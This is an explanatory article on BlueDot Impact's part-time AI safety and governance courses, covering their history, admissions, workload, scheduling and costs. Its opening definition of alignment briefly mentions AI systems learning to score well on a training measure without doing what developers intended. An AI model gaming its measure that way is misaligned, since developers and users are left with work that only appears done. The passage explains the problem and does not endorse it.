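# Part-time cohort courses on AI safety and AI governance for working professionals

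## What are these courses, and where did they come from?

Part-time cohort courses on AI safety and AI governance are short, mostly online and mostly free. Small groups read about the risks of artificial intelligence during the week, then meet to discuss the readings. Participants usually work while taking the courses. The largest provider is BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that grew out of a reading group in Cambridge, England. Other organisations run similar courses, as do many local groups, which often use BlueDot's reading lists.

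AI safety broadly means work to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether by accident or through misuse. The courses concentrate on the largest possible harms. Their early material was mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do.

AI alignment is the technical problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. It is hard partly because developers train a system by rewarding behaviour that scores well on some measure, and the system can learn to score well without doing what anyone wanted. AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI, such as a rule requiring companies to test a model for certain dangers before releasing it.

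### The parts of a course

Organisers divide a fixed reading list, the curriculum, into weekly topics. Participants work through it in a cohort, a group of about five to nine people who meet on a schedule until the course ends. A facilitator leads the discussions but does not lecture. BlueDot Impact asks for two to three hours of reading a week and a two-hour online discussion among about eight people. The weeks of reading and discussion are the learning phase, and some courses add a project phase afterwards, in which participants produce their own work. A round is one run of a course with its own start date, and a large round contains dozens of cohorts.

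Anyone can read the texts without joining a cohort, because the organisers publish their reading lists. Ngo offered the best-known list, *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, for reading alone or as part of a discussion course. A cohort adds a weekly meeting with people who expect the reading to be done, and many participants in 2021 told the organisers they valued it for that reason.

### Cambridge, 2020–21

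In 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge was an open discussion group, which Jamie Bernardi ran. People read a technical paper or a blog post and met to discuss it. Newcomers could not follow the conversation and did not come back, and experienced members kept explaining the same basic ideas. Even the regulars had large and fairly random gaps in their knowledge, since each had learned the subject from whatever they happened to read.

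Bernardi recalls that beginners elsewhere were usually told to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, or to talk to a researcher. Beginners could not tell which of the many posts were important and which were half-finished. Talking to researchers took up the researchers' time and favoured people confident enough to ask a stranger basic questions.

In November 2020 Dewi Erwan, an organiser at the student group Effective Altruism Cambridge, discussed the problem with Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge working on the foundations of alignment. Ngo offered to put together a curriculum. When Filan (2022) interviewed him for *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo was working on governance and forecasting at OpenAI and had previously been a research engineer at DeepMind.

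These courses took their format from the effective altruism movement (EA), whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. For years, EA student groups had run an introductory seminar that they called a fellowship, although it came with no stipend or post. Harvard's group rebuilt its version in 2018 under the name Arete and wrote the materials so that other groups could reuse them. The program lasted nine weeks, with about an hour of reading a week, a short form to fill in and an hour's discussion. The EA Forum, the movement's online forum, defines these fellowships as six to ten weeks of readings and discussions in groups of three to ten. A later fellowship at EA Cambridge followed the same basic format, with a facilitator, a weekly meeting of an hour and a half, and two to three hours of preparation.

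Ngo and Erwan kept nearly all of this but changed the subject to AI. Other organisers also applied the fellowship format to single problems. *Cause-specific fellowships*, an undated note for organisers by a group leader, lists eleven such seminars. Six were about AI, including workshops at Oxford and a course at Stanford and UCLA. Erwan ran or co-ran three of the eleven, on AI, global poverty and China.

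The pilot ran from January to March 2021. Ten leaders of local AI safety groups from around the world signed up, and Ngo and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, each led a cohort of five through seven weeks of material. The organisers chose these participants partly to test the reading list and partly because they hoped the participants would facilitate later rounds.

Ngo then revised the list heavily, and in late May the organisers opened applications to the public. Erwan had expected about 50 applications. He later gave the total as 268 in one place and 258 in another, while Bernardi remembers 230. Erwan attributed the unexpected demand partly to the pandemic, which had left many people stuck at home and willing to try a virtual programme.

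The summer 2021 round had 168 participants and 28 facilitators, most of them outside the UK. Ngo opened it in mid-July with a talk on machine learning for those who needed one. Participants then met in groups of about five for seven weekly 90-minute discussions, each with roughly two hours of reading beforehand. After that, they could spend about ten hours over four weeks on a project. Some applicants had asked for AI governance, so the organisers put together a short alternative reading list for the last three weeks of those cohorts. By the organisers' count, about 120 of the 168 participants attended at least three quarters of the discussions. By the third round, in early 2022, governance had its own track and facilitators could claim a stipend of £800.

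### RAISE, and the use of existing texts

RAISE (Road to AI Safety Excellence) was an earlier attempt to build an AI safety course. It aimed to supply researchers to a field that then had only about 100, according to *Road to AI Safety Excellence* on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much early writing on AI risk appeared. RAISE's founder, who posts there as toonalfrink, was an undergraduate in the Netherlands with ten to fifteen hours a week to spare.

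RAISE spent about two years writing its own teaching material. More than 80 volunteers signed up, but most did not show up consistently, and the founder gradually turned to paying people. The project never had more than two months of funding left, so the founder spent nearly all the working week on overheads while others produced the content. After the project moved into the EA Hotel, a residence for people doing this sort of work, the team grew to about four full-time members and finished a first version fairly quickly.

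Then a research organisation stopped its trial funding of RAISE, and a grant-making fund turned the project down. An attempt to study the course's effect had found no significant improvement. *Our plan for 2019-2020* proposed turning the project into a consultancy on AI safety education, but at least one sympathetic reader was unconvinced. RAISE closed in 2019.

In November 2021 the founder added a note to the project's post-mortem about why the Cambridge course was succeeding. The founder had expected the reason to be money, seniority or time, and was surprised to conclude that it was mainly the Cambridge organisers' use of existing texts, which made the work "orders of magnitude easier" and left them free to concentrate on delivery. Ngo replied that EA seminars had always used existing texts and that he had no time to write many new ones. He thought it mattered more that he had started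 with a particular group of people who had a problem, and had made the smallest thing that would solve it.

The founder's explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. The original post-mortem also lists a lack of contacts, funds and technical understanding among the reasons for RAISE's failure, and one sceptic's main complaint was that nobody there seemed to have done alignment research. For the Cambridge course, by contrast, Ngo chose the texts and Hubinger led one of the two pilot cohorts. The course could also draw on noticeably more existing texts than an organiser could have in 2018. Of the 28 core readings that Ngo listed for the seven discussion weeks of the early 2022 round, 11 are dated 2020 or later, after RAISE had shut.

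### Did the course build the field?

Bernardi, who went on to co-found BlueDot Impact with Erwan, later argued that the EA movement had spent years telling people AI safety was a pressing problem while offering them little to do about it. He says this created an "interest overhang", meaning more people wanted to learn than the existing materials could serve. He thinks the course gave them a structured introduction to the field and, just as importantly, a shared picture of it that they could then debate.

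Some researchers in the field did not want such a course. They had taught themselves from the original papers and thought any serious person could do the same. An insider had made a similar point to RAISE's founder, saying that the field needed better research more than it needed additional people. Bernardi concedes that someone willing to work through the sources alone would probably make a good researcher. But he answers that even very able people lose a lot of time building their own syllabus and may never find the best papers. He adds that there are too few such people for a field that has to grow.

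Other critics worried that the course would advertise AGI and so lead people to build it. Bernardi replies that most applicants said they wanted to work on safety, and that everyone was hearing about AGI anyway after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. He accepts that he did not satisfy everyone. His first reply relies on what applicants wrote on a form they hoped would get them in, and his second does not apply to the rounds of 2021 and early 2022, when the worry was most reasonable.

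Bernardi says the course was the gateway into alignment for thousands of technical people and brought policymakers up to speed on governance. He also says people regularly told his team that it had raised the level of conversation in job interviews at alignment organisations. These are a founder's impressions, though he was well placed to form them. He acknowledges that firmer evidence is hard to get, because people take the course when the subject already interests them. Most had read a book or a few blog posts about AI safety before they applied, and nobody can observe what they would have done without the course. He also says that five hours a week for eight weeks will not teach anyone machine learning.

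Some outside evidence supports the claim about a shared picture of the field. One AI safety researcher who doesn't run courses reports sending newcomers to BlueDot's curriculum far more often than to the course itself, and sees colleagues doing the same. At the start of 2024, BlueDot Impact estimated that more than 100 local groups were running courses from its curricula, without much encouragement. More recently, *Reading group for BlueDot AGI Strategy curriculum*, by Dillan, advertised two unaffiliated groups for the week of 31 August 2026, each meeting on Zoom for an hour every evening to cover one unit. Much of any effect the course had on the field may therefore have come from the reading list, which reached people who never joined a cohort and whom BlueDot cannot count.

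### BlueDot Impact

The team behind the AGI course and a sister course on alternative proteins founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022. Erwan had by then been executive director of Effective Altruism Cambridge, according to Hear This Idea's *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022). The team set up a separate organisation so that its staff could work only on courses. In its launch announcement, BlueDot Impact said it aimed to get more people to work on the world's most pressing problems "in an informed way". It was meant for people with the right skills and some interest who wanted support before moving into a new career.

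At the start of 2023 the courses were on a static web page, and staff could not tell whether anyone had done the reading. Attendance records depended on patchy self-reports, and moving one participant to another cohort took someone five to ten minutes. During that year BlueDot Impact built an online platform, the Course Hub, where participants tick off readings as they finish them. It also built a video-meeting system that logs attendance and a tool that lets people switch cohorts automatically. BlueDot Impact estimated that, with the same number of staff, it could now launch a course every month instead of every four or five months. The alignment and governance courses ran under the name AI Safety Fundamentals (originally AGI Safety Fundamentals) until BlueDot moved them to its own site.

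BlueDot Impact's *About us* page gives 400 participants for 2022, 900 people trained in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and a total of more than 10,000 by 2026. The page uses "trained" and "have taken" for the same total, so it appears to count everyone who took a course, whether or not they finished. The figures for 2022 and 2023 add up to 1,300, which is hard to reconcile with the organisation's review of 2023, which claimed over 2,000 graduates of the AI safety courses since 2022.

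By 2026 BlueDot Impact had raised $71 million, employed 20 people and moved its headquarters to San Francisco. Its stated mission was now "to build the workforce that protects humanity". Courses had become one of several activities, alongside in-person programmes and $12.6 million in grants to people changing career or starting projects. In *Startup studio*, an undated call for founders, BlueDot Impact estimated that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety and argued that the number should reach 100,000 by 2030.

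BlueDot Impact explained in its review of 2023 that it taught part-time because it expected the most ambitious and skilled people to be in time-intensive roles already. All its courses then took about five hours a week for two to three months. The weekly meeting is older than that assumption and came from student societies, which had to fit their seminars around lectures.

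## Who takes the courses, and how are they chosen?

In the organisers' feedback survey for the summer 2021 round, respondents' median age was 24, and ages ranged from 16 to 41. Of the respondents, 82% were men, 18% were women, and 70% were white. Only 83 of the 168 participants filled in the survey, and they could skip the questions about themselves, so the figures may not hold for the whole round. The median age also doesn't show how many had jobs, since a 24-year-old could be a master's student or two years into a career.

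In an article about advertising its June 2024 alignment course, BlueDot Impact said its most typical participant was a working professional with a background in computer science, machine learning or software engineering. This person lived in a developed English-speaking country, often the US or UK, and usually had several years of experience.

"Most typical" could still mean well under half of participants. The March 2024 alignment round also included undergraduates, PhD students, postdocs, professors and a few high-school students. BlueDot Impact does not appear to have published a breakdown by age or career stage for any round since 2021, so the share of participants with full-time jobs is unknown. That share has probably risen, because staff now favour professionals when choosing applicants.

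Participants come mostly from richer countries. In *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) reported that, among participants whose country he knew, 94% of those he considered strong and 81% of the rest came from countries with a GDP per head above $20,000. Jones, who worked on the course at BlueDot Impact, suggested several possible reasons, including better schooling, more free time and better internet connections. He decided not to use country in admissions, partly because it seemed unfair.

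The intended audience now depends on the course. Most people start with AGI Strategy, a general introduction. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* lists three target groups: experienced people in fields such as policy, security or engineering who want to redirect their skills, people already heading for safety or governance jobs, and newcomers ready to make a big change. Recent cohorts have included teachers, lawyers, doctors and community organisers. BlueDot Impact intends its narrower Technical AI Safety course for machine learning researchers, software engineers and policy professionals who need technical grounding, and it requires a basic understanding of how developers train large language models. AI Safety Fundamentals' earlier *AI Governance Course* listed policymakers, policy researchers and technical people as the main audience, but the organisers expected at least a quarter of those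 accepted to fit none of these descriptions.

BlueDot Impact considered charging a fee in 2024 but decided against it, partly because several potentially very strong participants said in interviews that the cost would stop them from taking part. This was particularly common among civil servants and students. The most that applicants would pay ranged from $85 to $2,000, and some would have distrusted a course that cost less than $500.

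### Applications and places

The organisers accepted most applicants in 2021 and 2022, but BlueDot Impact now rejects most, at least for the two courses with recent figures.

| Course and date | Applications | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI safety, summer 2021 | 258 or 268 | 168 | 63–65% |
| AI alignment, 2022 | 450 | 342 | 76% |
| AI alignment, March 2024 | over 1,000 | no figure | no figure |
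| AGI Strategy, April 2026 | no figure | no figure | under 50% |
| Frontier AI Governance, undated | no figure | no figure | about 25% |

The two most recent rejection rates come from posts that BlueDot Impact wrote to help people decide whether to apply. In *Is the AGI strategy course right for you*, it said it rejected more than half of applications. For Frontier AI Governance, it said it rejected about 75%, and that most of those people were not bad candidates but had applied to the wrong course. That rate therefore partly reflects confusion about what the course is for. There is no comparable rate for 2025. BlueDot Impact's undated post *Announcing Incubator Week v2* mentions more than 2,000 applications so far, apparently to AGI Strategy and Technical AI Safety combined.

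The number of facilitators also limits places. Jones says the team had debated whether to aim for admitting every good applicant or for admitting only good ones, but it rarely had the choice because it could usually accept only as many people as its facilitators could take.

### From application to decision

In 2021 the organisers asked applicants vague questions, such as what they would like to learn about AI safety. Some applicants wrote a great deal and others a single sentence. The organisers later said this had made their decisions inconsistent and had probably led them to reject good candidates who wrote briefly.

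Jones (2024) describes a more formal procedure in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*. Applicants filled in an online form, and staff based most decisions on the answers to three open questions. BlueDot Impact initially suggested a limit of four sentences per answer, but later raised it to seven because some applicants found four too short. It also stopped asking which university applicants had attended, because this was a poor predictor of success.

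Staff at BlueDot Impact used to read every application and score it by hand against written criteria, usually from 1 to 5 on each. In 2024 the organisation began giving this job to an AI system. Jones says a pilot found that AI could score as accurately as people if the criteria were clear enough and staff adjusted the prompt, though he gives no figures for how often the two agreed.

Staff still made the decisions, reading each application alongside its AI scores and giving it one of five grades, from "strong no" to "strong yes". They rarely relied on the total score and looked instead for particular combinations of scores. After a second pass, they usually accepted everyone graded "weak yes" or "strong yes" and some of those graded "neutral". The accepted "neutral" applicants made up a quarter of the people on the course. Reading the applications took several days, even with AI scoring.

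BlueDot Impact published the scoring code and tells applicants in its privacy policy that they can ask for a person to redo the scoring. Most accepted applicants who were interviewed had assumed the process was automatic, and they were generally surprised to learn that people were involved. Jones worried that an AI system might repeatedly mark down the same kinds of unusual applicant. Staff used criteria meant to flag such people for another look, but he admits that nobody had rigorously tested whether this worked.

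Applications for the March 2024 round closed on 7 February, and 86% of would-be participants had an answer by 9 February. In earlier rounds, people had waited more than two weeks. Those accepted confirmed their place by submitting their availability.

### How well do the grades predict anything?

Jones checked the grades against what people later did on the course. Facilitators singled out 11% of the "strong yes" participants as especially promising, compared with 5% of the others, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.04). The grades did not help predict the other measures. In the "strong yes" group, 14% produced a high-quality project, compared with 12% of the others, and 28% missed at most one session, compared with 30% of the others.

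He suspects that the highest-graded people were often keener but also busier, and that the two effects cancelled out. Many held senior jobs, and some told him they saw no need for a project because they were already doing similar work for their employer. If he is right, the process may have picked people well suited to AI safety work who had less time for the course.

Jones also notes that people graded "neutral" made up 20% of strong participants but 25% of the course, and takes this as a sign that the grades were somewhat predictive. But he automatically counted everyone graded "strong yes" as a strong participant, which would have lowered the neutral share of that group even if the grades were not predictive.

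All these comparisons leave out the people BlueDot Impact rejected, who had no chance to do a project or impress a facilitator. Jones looked up a few of them and concluded the team probably should have accepted them, because they had strong skills and were now working in AI safety or seriously trying to.

For the next round, Jones planned to start favouring PhD students, who had produced high-quality projects at the highest rate (27%, compared with 6% for postdocs and professors). He would keep favouring professionals, who attended most reliably, and ask high-school students for a firmer commitment. He would also use writing quality to decide borderline cases, because the strong participants had all written clear applications. This probably helps people who are fluent in English. Jones also concedes that the link between clear applications and strong participants may be partly circular, since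 clear writing counted towards a project's rating.

### What BlueDot Impact looks for

Staff mainly want a believable account of what the applicant will do after the course. BlueDot Impact's *Top Mistakes in AI Alignment Course Applications* (2024) sorted the rejected applications from the June 2024 round by their main fault. Of those applicants, 54% were too vague about how the course would lead to useful work, 35% misunderstood what the course was for, and only about 5% mainly lacked relevant skills or impressive achievements. For the April 2024 governance round, BlueDot Impact found that 37% were too vague, 32% misunderstood the course and 17% had too convoluted a plan.

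These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. For the alignment round, a language model assigned the categories after staff had made their decisions, so the categories played no part in those decisions. Staff then checked random samples. The analysis also covered only rejected applications, so it can't show how many successful applicants were just as vague.

BlueDot Impact uses invented examples to show which working professionals suit its courses. A lawyer at Ireland's data protection regulator who will shape the regulator's AI policy is a good fit for the governance course, while a bank's lawyer who wants help complying with the EU AI Act is a poor one. Career changers can also be a good fit if they have already tested their plan. The example is an actuary who has talked to people in AI governance research and spent an afternoon building a spreadsheet to estimate how much AI adds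 to cybersecurity risk.

By 2026 BlueDot Impact wanted more evidence of action from applicants. For AGI Strategy, it looked for people already applying for jobs, going to events, building things or writing, and it asked applicants whether they would act fully on the course within six months. It said it had rejected plenty of people from prestigious institutions who had sent three-word applications. For Frontier AI Governance, applicants must also name a specific gap in their knowledge that the course would fill. BlueDot expects them to have completed AGI Strategy but may still reject them if their main plan is to take another course.

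This makes sense for an organisation that wants to move people into jobs quickly. It also means that many participants were already moving into the field, which makes it harder to tell how much the course changed their careers.

### How people hear about the courses

Personal recommendations bring in most participants. In the March 2024 round, 51% of applicants and 60% of those accepted said someone had recommended the course. The effective altruism community accounted for 20% of accepted participants, 80,000 Hours (a careers organisation that grew out of the same movement) for another 15%, and search engines for 8%.

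Acceptance rates varied widely with where applicants had heard of the course. BlueDot Impact accepted 63% of those who came through LessWrong and 58% from 80,000 Hours, but only 15% from Rational Animations, a YouTube channel, and 14% from its own LinkedIn adverts. Staff did not score applicants on where they had heard of the course. Jones thinks those from LessWrong and 80,000 Hours did better because they were more likely to share BlueDot Impact's view of AI safety and had thought about how they might contribute. So although anyone can apply, people already close to the movement that produced the courses have had an advantage.

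Advertising can reach other people, but it went badly in March 2024. A third of the few participants it brought in dropped out, and none met Jones's definition of a strong participant. BlueDot Impact then tried advertising on five platforms for the June round, and *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) gives the results.

| Platform | Cost per click | Cost per application | Cost per accepted applicant |
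|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | £1.67 | £75.83 | £227.59 |
| Twitter | £0.20 | £136.82 | £345.30 |
| Blind | £0.58 | £804.89 | none accepted |
| Reddit | £0.17 | £1,574.55 | none accepted |
| DEV Community | £9.73 | no applications | none accepted |

Cheap clicks were poor value, because one application took about 45 clicks on LinkedIn and roughly 700 on Twitter. The costs imply that BlueDot Impact accepted about a third of the LinkedIn applicants, up from 14% in March. Accepted applicants may still drop out, so the cost per person who finished was higher than the cost per accepted applicant.

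### How many people have taken a course?

BlueDot Impact has described its past participants in different terms, which do not seem to cover the same people. *Who we are* said that over 2,000 people had "graduated" from its AI safety courses since 2022. In May 2024, *Am I the right fit for BlueDot's courses* said that BlueDot Impact had "supported" over 2,000 people through its courses on AI safety and on pandemics.

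BlueDot Impact (2025) next reported that it had "trained" about 5,000 people across technical AI safety, AI policy and biosecurity, and that around 1,000 "graduates" worked in high-impact jobs. The yearly figures on its *About us* page add up to 4,800 for 2022 to 2024, which is consistent with the total of about 5,000.

The totals for 2026 are harder to reconcile. In April, BlueDot Impact claimed in its profile on the jobs site Impactpool that it had trained over 7,000 people, and told AGI Strategy applicants that it had a community of more than 8,000. In July, it still gave the total as over 5,000 in a summary on its own website and called them all "professionals", although its courses had also taken undergraduates and school pupils. The *About us* page has since put the number who have taken a course at over 10,000. The AGI Strategy page gives two totals, more than 10,000 "alumni" and 12,000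 people "trained".

Some of these numbers are probably out of date. "Alumni" most likely means everyone who took a course, including people who dropped out, since that total matches the one on the *About us* page. The total may also count some people more than once, because BlueDot Impact encourages people to take AGI Strategy and then specialise. The 10,000 is best read as a rough total of people who started a course, in biosecurity as well as AI.

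## How do the courses fit around a full-time job?

Most people who apply to BlueDot Impact's courses have a full-time commitment or are between opportunities, according to the organization's May 2024 article for applicants, *How flexible is my time commitment on BlueDot courses*. A full-time commitment could be a job or a degree, and either leaves mostly evenings and weekends for a course.

### How many hours the courses take

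The organisers raised the workload after 2021 and have since divided the material into shorter courses.

| Course | Preparation per week | Weekly meeting | Weeks | Learning phase | Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI safety, summer 2021 | about 2 hours | 1.5 hours | 7 | 24.5 hours | about 10 hours, optional |
| AI alignment, 2024 | 2–3 hours | 2 hours | 8 | about 40 hours | about 20 hours |
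| AGI Strategy, 2026 | 3 hours | 2 hours | 5 | 25 hours | none |
| Technical AI Safety, 2026 | 2–3 hours | 2 hours | 6 | 30 hours | a separate 30-hour course |

In 2024, someone who did everything on the alignment course needed about 60 hours over roughly three months, compared with about 35 hours in 2021. The 2024 course combined an introduction, technical material and a project, which BlueDot Impact now teaches separately. AGI Strategy and Frontier AI Governance take 25 hours each, and Technical AI Safety takes 30. Someone who takes AGI Strategy first, as BlueDot strongly recommends, and then Technical AI Safety and the project course will spend 85 hours in all. But a person with a job can stop after five weeks with a certificate, or wait for a quieter month before applying for the next course.

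All these figures are the organisers' estimates, and participants have tended to take longer. The 2021 plan implied 3.5 hours a week, but survey respondents said they had spent 4.8 on average, including the discussion. Over seven weeks that comes to nearly 34 hours instead of 24.5. One respondent spent 85 hours reading all the core texts and most of the optional ones, summarising everything and going to most of the guest talks. Only about half the participants answered the survey, and they may have been keener than the rest.

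By 2024, the organisers' estimate of about five hours a week was close to what people had spent in 2021, but some participants still ran over. Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, found that 3% of survey responses complained about the intensity of the material or underestimated reading times. The true share who ran over is probably higher, because the survey only asked what hadn't been great about the course, and people named whatever had bothered them most. After the June round, Jones accepted that the estimates for technical readings were often too low, but said no single estimate could suit everyone because people differ in reading speed, prior knowledge and how carefully they study.

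The reading can take longer than suggested, even for people who know some machine learning. In *Blue Dot AI Alignment Course* (2024), a machine learning researcher reports taking "a lot longer" than the suggested two to three hours because they often had to look up background. They still recommended the course.

Some of the extra time is voluntary. One past participant told Clifford, in *Thread*, that they usually prepared for two to three hours but sometimes for as many as five. In the longer weeks they followed up references and looked for weaknesses in the assigned texts, and they felt that this helped them get more out of the course. Most people do less extra work. In March 2024, few of the optional readings had more than 20 readers.

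Projects are harder to keep within the limit. Some participants in the June 2024 round, and one facilitator, thought 20 hours was too little for a substantial piece of work. They also pointed out that several of BlueDot's own suggested projects would take a beginner longer than that.

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how many hours people spend on the 2026 courses. In *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course*, a participant who works on science and innovation in Nigeria also gives a figure of about 25 hours, but credits it to BlueDot. If people now overran by the same proportion as in 2021, a week with five hours of planned work would take nearly seven.

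### Finding a time to meet

Class times depend on when participants are free. Accepted applicants enter their availability, and software looks for a slot that suits six to eight people with similar knowledge and a facilitator who knows more than they do. BlueDot then sends each participant a regular weekly time, which they can change. Participants live in many time zones, so the same meeting may be after work for some and before work for others.

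The software can't do much for people who offer too little time. In March 2024 some applicants entered single free hours, too short for a two-hour meeting, so BlueDot changed the form to require longer blocks. Others had very few free slots or answered late. Even so, 93% of people who had confirmed a place attended their first meeting. Jones took this as a sign that the times were convenient for the vast majority, but first-meeting attendance is weaker evidence about week six, when a deadline or work trip may have come up.

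Participants may also have to make arrangements quickly. The March 2024 course began three and a half weeks after applications closed, and for the June round BlueDot cut the gap before the first discussions to 15 days. A short wait helps keep people interested, but it may be awkward for anyone who needs a manager's approval for a regular afternoon off. Until early 2024, applicants didn't know the course dates. One told BlueDot they had wanted to know whether they could go on holiday and how the course would fit with work.

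BlueDot runs each course week from Sunday to Saturday, so its two weekend days fall on different weekends. People who are only free at weekends can be away for one weekend and still attend that week's discussion. Someone who normally meets on Saturday can join another cohort on the Sunday six days earlier, and someone who normally meets on Sunday can join one the following Saturday.

Workplace software can also cause small problems. Some participants had trouble receiving calendar invitations in Microsoft 365, and one asked BlueDot to switch from Zoom to Microsoft Teams because government computers supported Teams better.

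### Switching cohorts

A participant who can't make a meeting can join a different cohort for that week. Someone who misses a Wednesday meeting, for example, can take the same session on Saturday. BlueDot says there are usually 10 to 30 cohorts to choose from, depending on the size of the course, and people can switch as often as they like. In 2021 they had to message the organiser, persuade the whole cohort to move, or skip the discussion.

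Participants in the March 2024 round made 1,052 requests to switch, and staff had to handle about 158 of them (15%) by hand. Before BlueDot automated the process, each switch took staff five to ten minutes. At that rate, all 1,052 would have taken between 88 and 175 hours.

So many requests to switch times suggest that a lot of participants couldn't keep the same two hours free every week for three months. It's unclear how many people had this problem, since one person could make any number of requests. Work wasn't necessarily the cause, since people might also have switched because of childcare, illness or convenience.

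The requests that staff handled also had mixed causes. Some came from people with so little free time that no existing session suited them, but others came from people who couldn't load the automatic tool, which at one point stopped working altogether. Later in the round, BlueDot began asking for a reason and explained how much trouble the requests caused, and the number of requests then fell considerably. Jones admits that some people may have missed sessions instead of making a request.

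Switching also causes problems for other participants. One participant in the March round complained that only two or three people came regularly to their cohort. When BlueDot Impact interviewed participants in the June 2024 round, some said they had enjoyed joining a new group and getting straight to work. Others felt less connected to people they didn't know and were more hesitant to speak. Jones thought BlueDot had struck about the right balance between flexible times and stable groups, though he planned to keep watching it.

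BlueDot itself sometimes moves participants between cohorts. When attendance fell unevenly in the June round, staff broke up the smallest cohorts, so some participants lost a meeting time they had planned around. In March, BlueDot had reshuffled everyone at the start of the project phase. One participant disliked having both a new team and a new time, and BlueDot kept cohorts together in the next round.

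In March 2024 BlueDot began automatically removing anyone who missed two meetings in a row, which could include someone on a two-week holiday. A software bug also removed several people who should have stayed.

### How people make room for the work

Almost all the participants BlueDot interviewed from the June 2024 round were already very busy, including one who was travelling through different time zones for different jobs. Some blocked out regular preparation time, while others read whenever they could or just before the meeting. One had agreed with their manager to spend a day a week on the course as professional development.

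Several people listened to the readings while exercising or doing other things. Participants in the March round also liked being able to read on their phones on public transport. BlueDot suggests that people can prepare in spare 20-minute blocks, which is believable for a short article but probably less so for a technical paper. One person who replied to Clifford wished they had done the readings more than a day ahead so they could send the facilitator questions.

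One interviewee found it very helpful to send the facilitator written questions before each session, but stopped as the pressure of their job increased. BlueDot also invited people who had dropped out to talk, but none replied. The interviews therefore cover how people who finished the learning phase managed it, and may miss people whose jobs made finishing impossible.

Few of these people seem to have had formal support from an employer. Colleagues can organise their own study group using BlueDot's reading lists, exercises and discussion documents, which are open to anyone. Landes's *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)* lists workplace groups among the intended users. Members of an independent group don't receive a BlueDot certificate or access to its Slack community. BlueDot doesn't normally run courses inside companies, but it may make exceptions where it expects a particularly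 large effect.

*AGI Strategy for Leaders in Government*, an adapted version of BlueDot's course, takes place during office hours. It is advertised as five weekly 90-minute sessions at 9 a.m., each starting with a 20-minute briefing. Participants prepare for two hours before each session, using material from the original course. The total is 17.5 hours, 30% less than the original, and the discussions deal directly with the officials' own work, such as state budgets and the security of public agencies.

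### What the courses cost participants

BlueDot's courses are free. In 2024 it considered charging for them, both to depend less on grants and to find out whether participants valued the courses enough to pay. It asked applicants what price would be so low that they would doubt the quality, and what price would be so high that they wouldn't buy.

No single price would work, because many of the price ranges people gave didn't overlap, including those of people BlueDot thought could be strong participants. A price that one person found suspiciously cheap was more than another could accept.

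People who had already taken a course said they would have paid much more, but only because they now knew what it was worth. Jones noted that they no longer had any reason to buy it, so their answers probably overstated what they would have paid. Most new applicants named far lower amounts.

The civil servants and students who said a fee would stop them from taking part earned less than technology workers and, unlike those workers, couldn't get an employer to pay. A fee could therefore have excluded many of the people a governance course is most meant to reach. BlueDot could presumably have charged companies and kept places free for everyone else, but Jones doesn't discuss this.

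BlueDot has also paid some of the costs of taking part. In the March 2024 round it reimbursed seven people for better microphones, up to £30 each, and offered grants of £50 to £2,000 for project expenses such as computing time. The median grant was £200. Participants had to pay first and claim the money back, which is easier for people with a salary.

### Five days or five weeks

BlueDot Impact now offers most of its courses in both part-time and intensive formats. AGI Strategy takes five weeks part-time or five days intensively, and Technical AI Safety takes six weeks or six days. Both courses require about five hours per week in the part-time format or per day in the intensive format. BlueDot recommends the intensive format to people who can clear a week and want to move fast, and the part-time format to people with other commitments.

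The intensive format grew out of earlier one-week courses. BlueDot Impact's *Intro to Transformative AI* had 20 places, filled on a rolling basis. A similar course for economists, *Economics of Transformative AI Fast-Track*, was for people who enjoy "rapid, focused immersion".

Few people could add five hours of study to a full working day, so most employees would need to take a week's leave. The intensive format is more practical for people who are between jobs, freelancers who can turn down work for a week, and employees whose managers count the course as training. It also leaves less time to catch up on a difficult paper, because the next meeting is the following day, while part-time participants can return to the paper at the weekend. An overrun like the one in 2021 would turn each five-hour day into almost seven hours.

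BlueDot says the two formats "both end in the same place". This is a reasonable description of the content, since the reading and discussion time are the same, but it doesn't show whether people remember as much or go on to do as much. BlueDot doesn't appear to have published figures comparing the two groups, such as test results, completion rates or later careers.

A difference could go in either direction. Participants in 2021 advised others to read several days before the meeting to leave time for reflection, which is impossible on a daily schedule. On the other hand, work or illness is less likely to interrupt a five-day course. Jones thought adding one week to the June 2024 course had probably lowered attendance.

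Research on ordinary college courses doesn't settle the matter. In *Higher Ed in Half the Time*, Kidd reviewed studies of shortened courses and noted that the results are hard to compare because the courses varied in length. She focused on half-semester undergraduate courses, which are far longer than five days. Even a direct comparison of BlueDot's participants would need care, because people who can take a week off may already be freer to change jobs.

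### Whether a slow route still makes sense

Some people argue that anyone who wants to work on AI safety should act immediately. In a podcast episode from late 2026, Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours asked listeners to make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas. She thinks AI companies may soon hand over most AI development to their own models, and that 2027 could be the last year in which most people can make a difference. She accepts that there may be more time.

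Rodriguez cites a calculation by Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving, one of 80,000 Hours' biggest funders. If a person needs three months to learn the field, find a job and get up to speed, a year leaves nine months of useful work. Waiting one extra month would lose more than a tenth of that useful time.

The part-time version of AGI Strategy takes about a month longer than the intensive one, so on these assumptions it could have roughly that cost. Taking Technical AI Safety afterwards would increase the gap, because the two courses together take eleven weeks part-time, nearly all of Zabel's three months, but eleven days in the intensive format.

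This calculation applies only if people finish the course before looking for work. A part-time participant can apply for jobs and talk to people in the field during the same five weeks, and still has a salary if the applications fail. Rodriguez herself recommends online courses like BlueDot's as a good place to start, and suggests beginning with something as small as one application or one evening of reading. She also says AI safety organisations want people who already understand the field, so skipping the reading may not lead to a job sooner.

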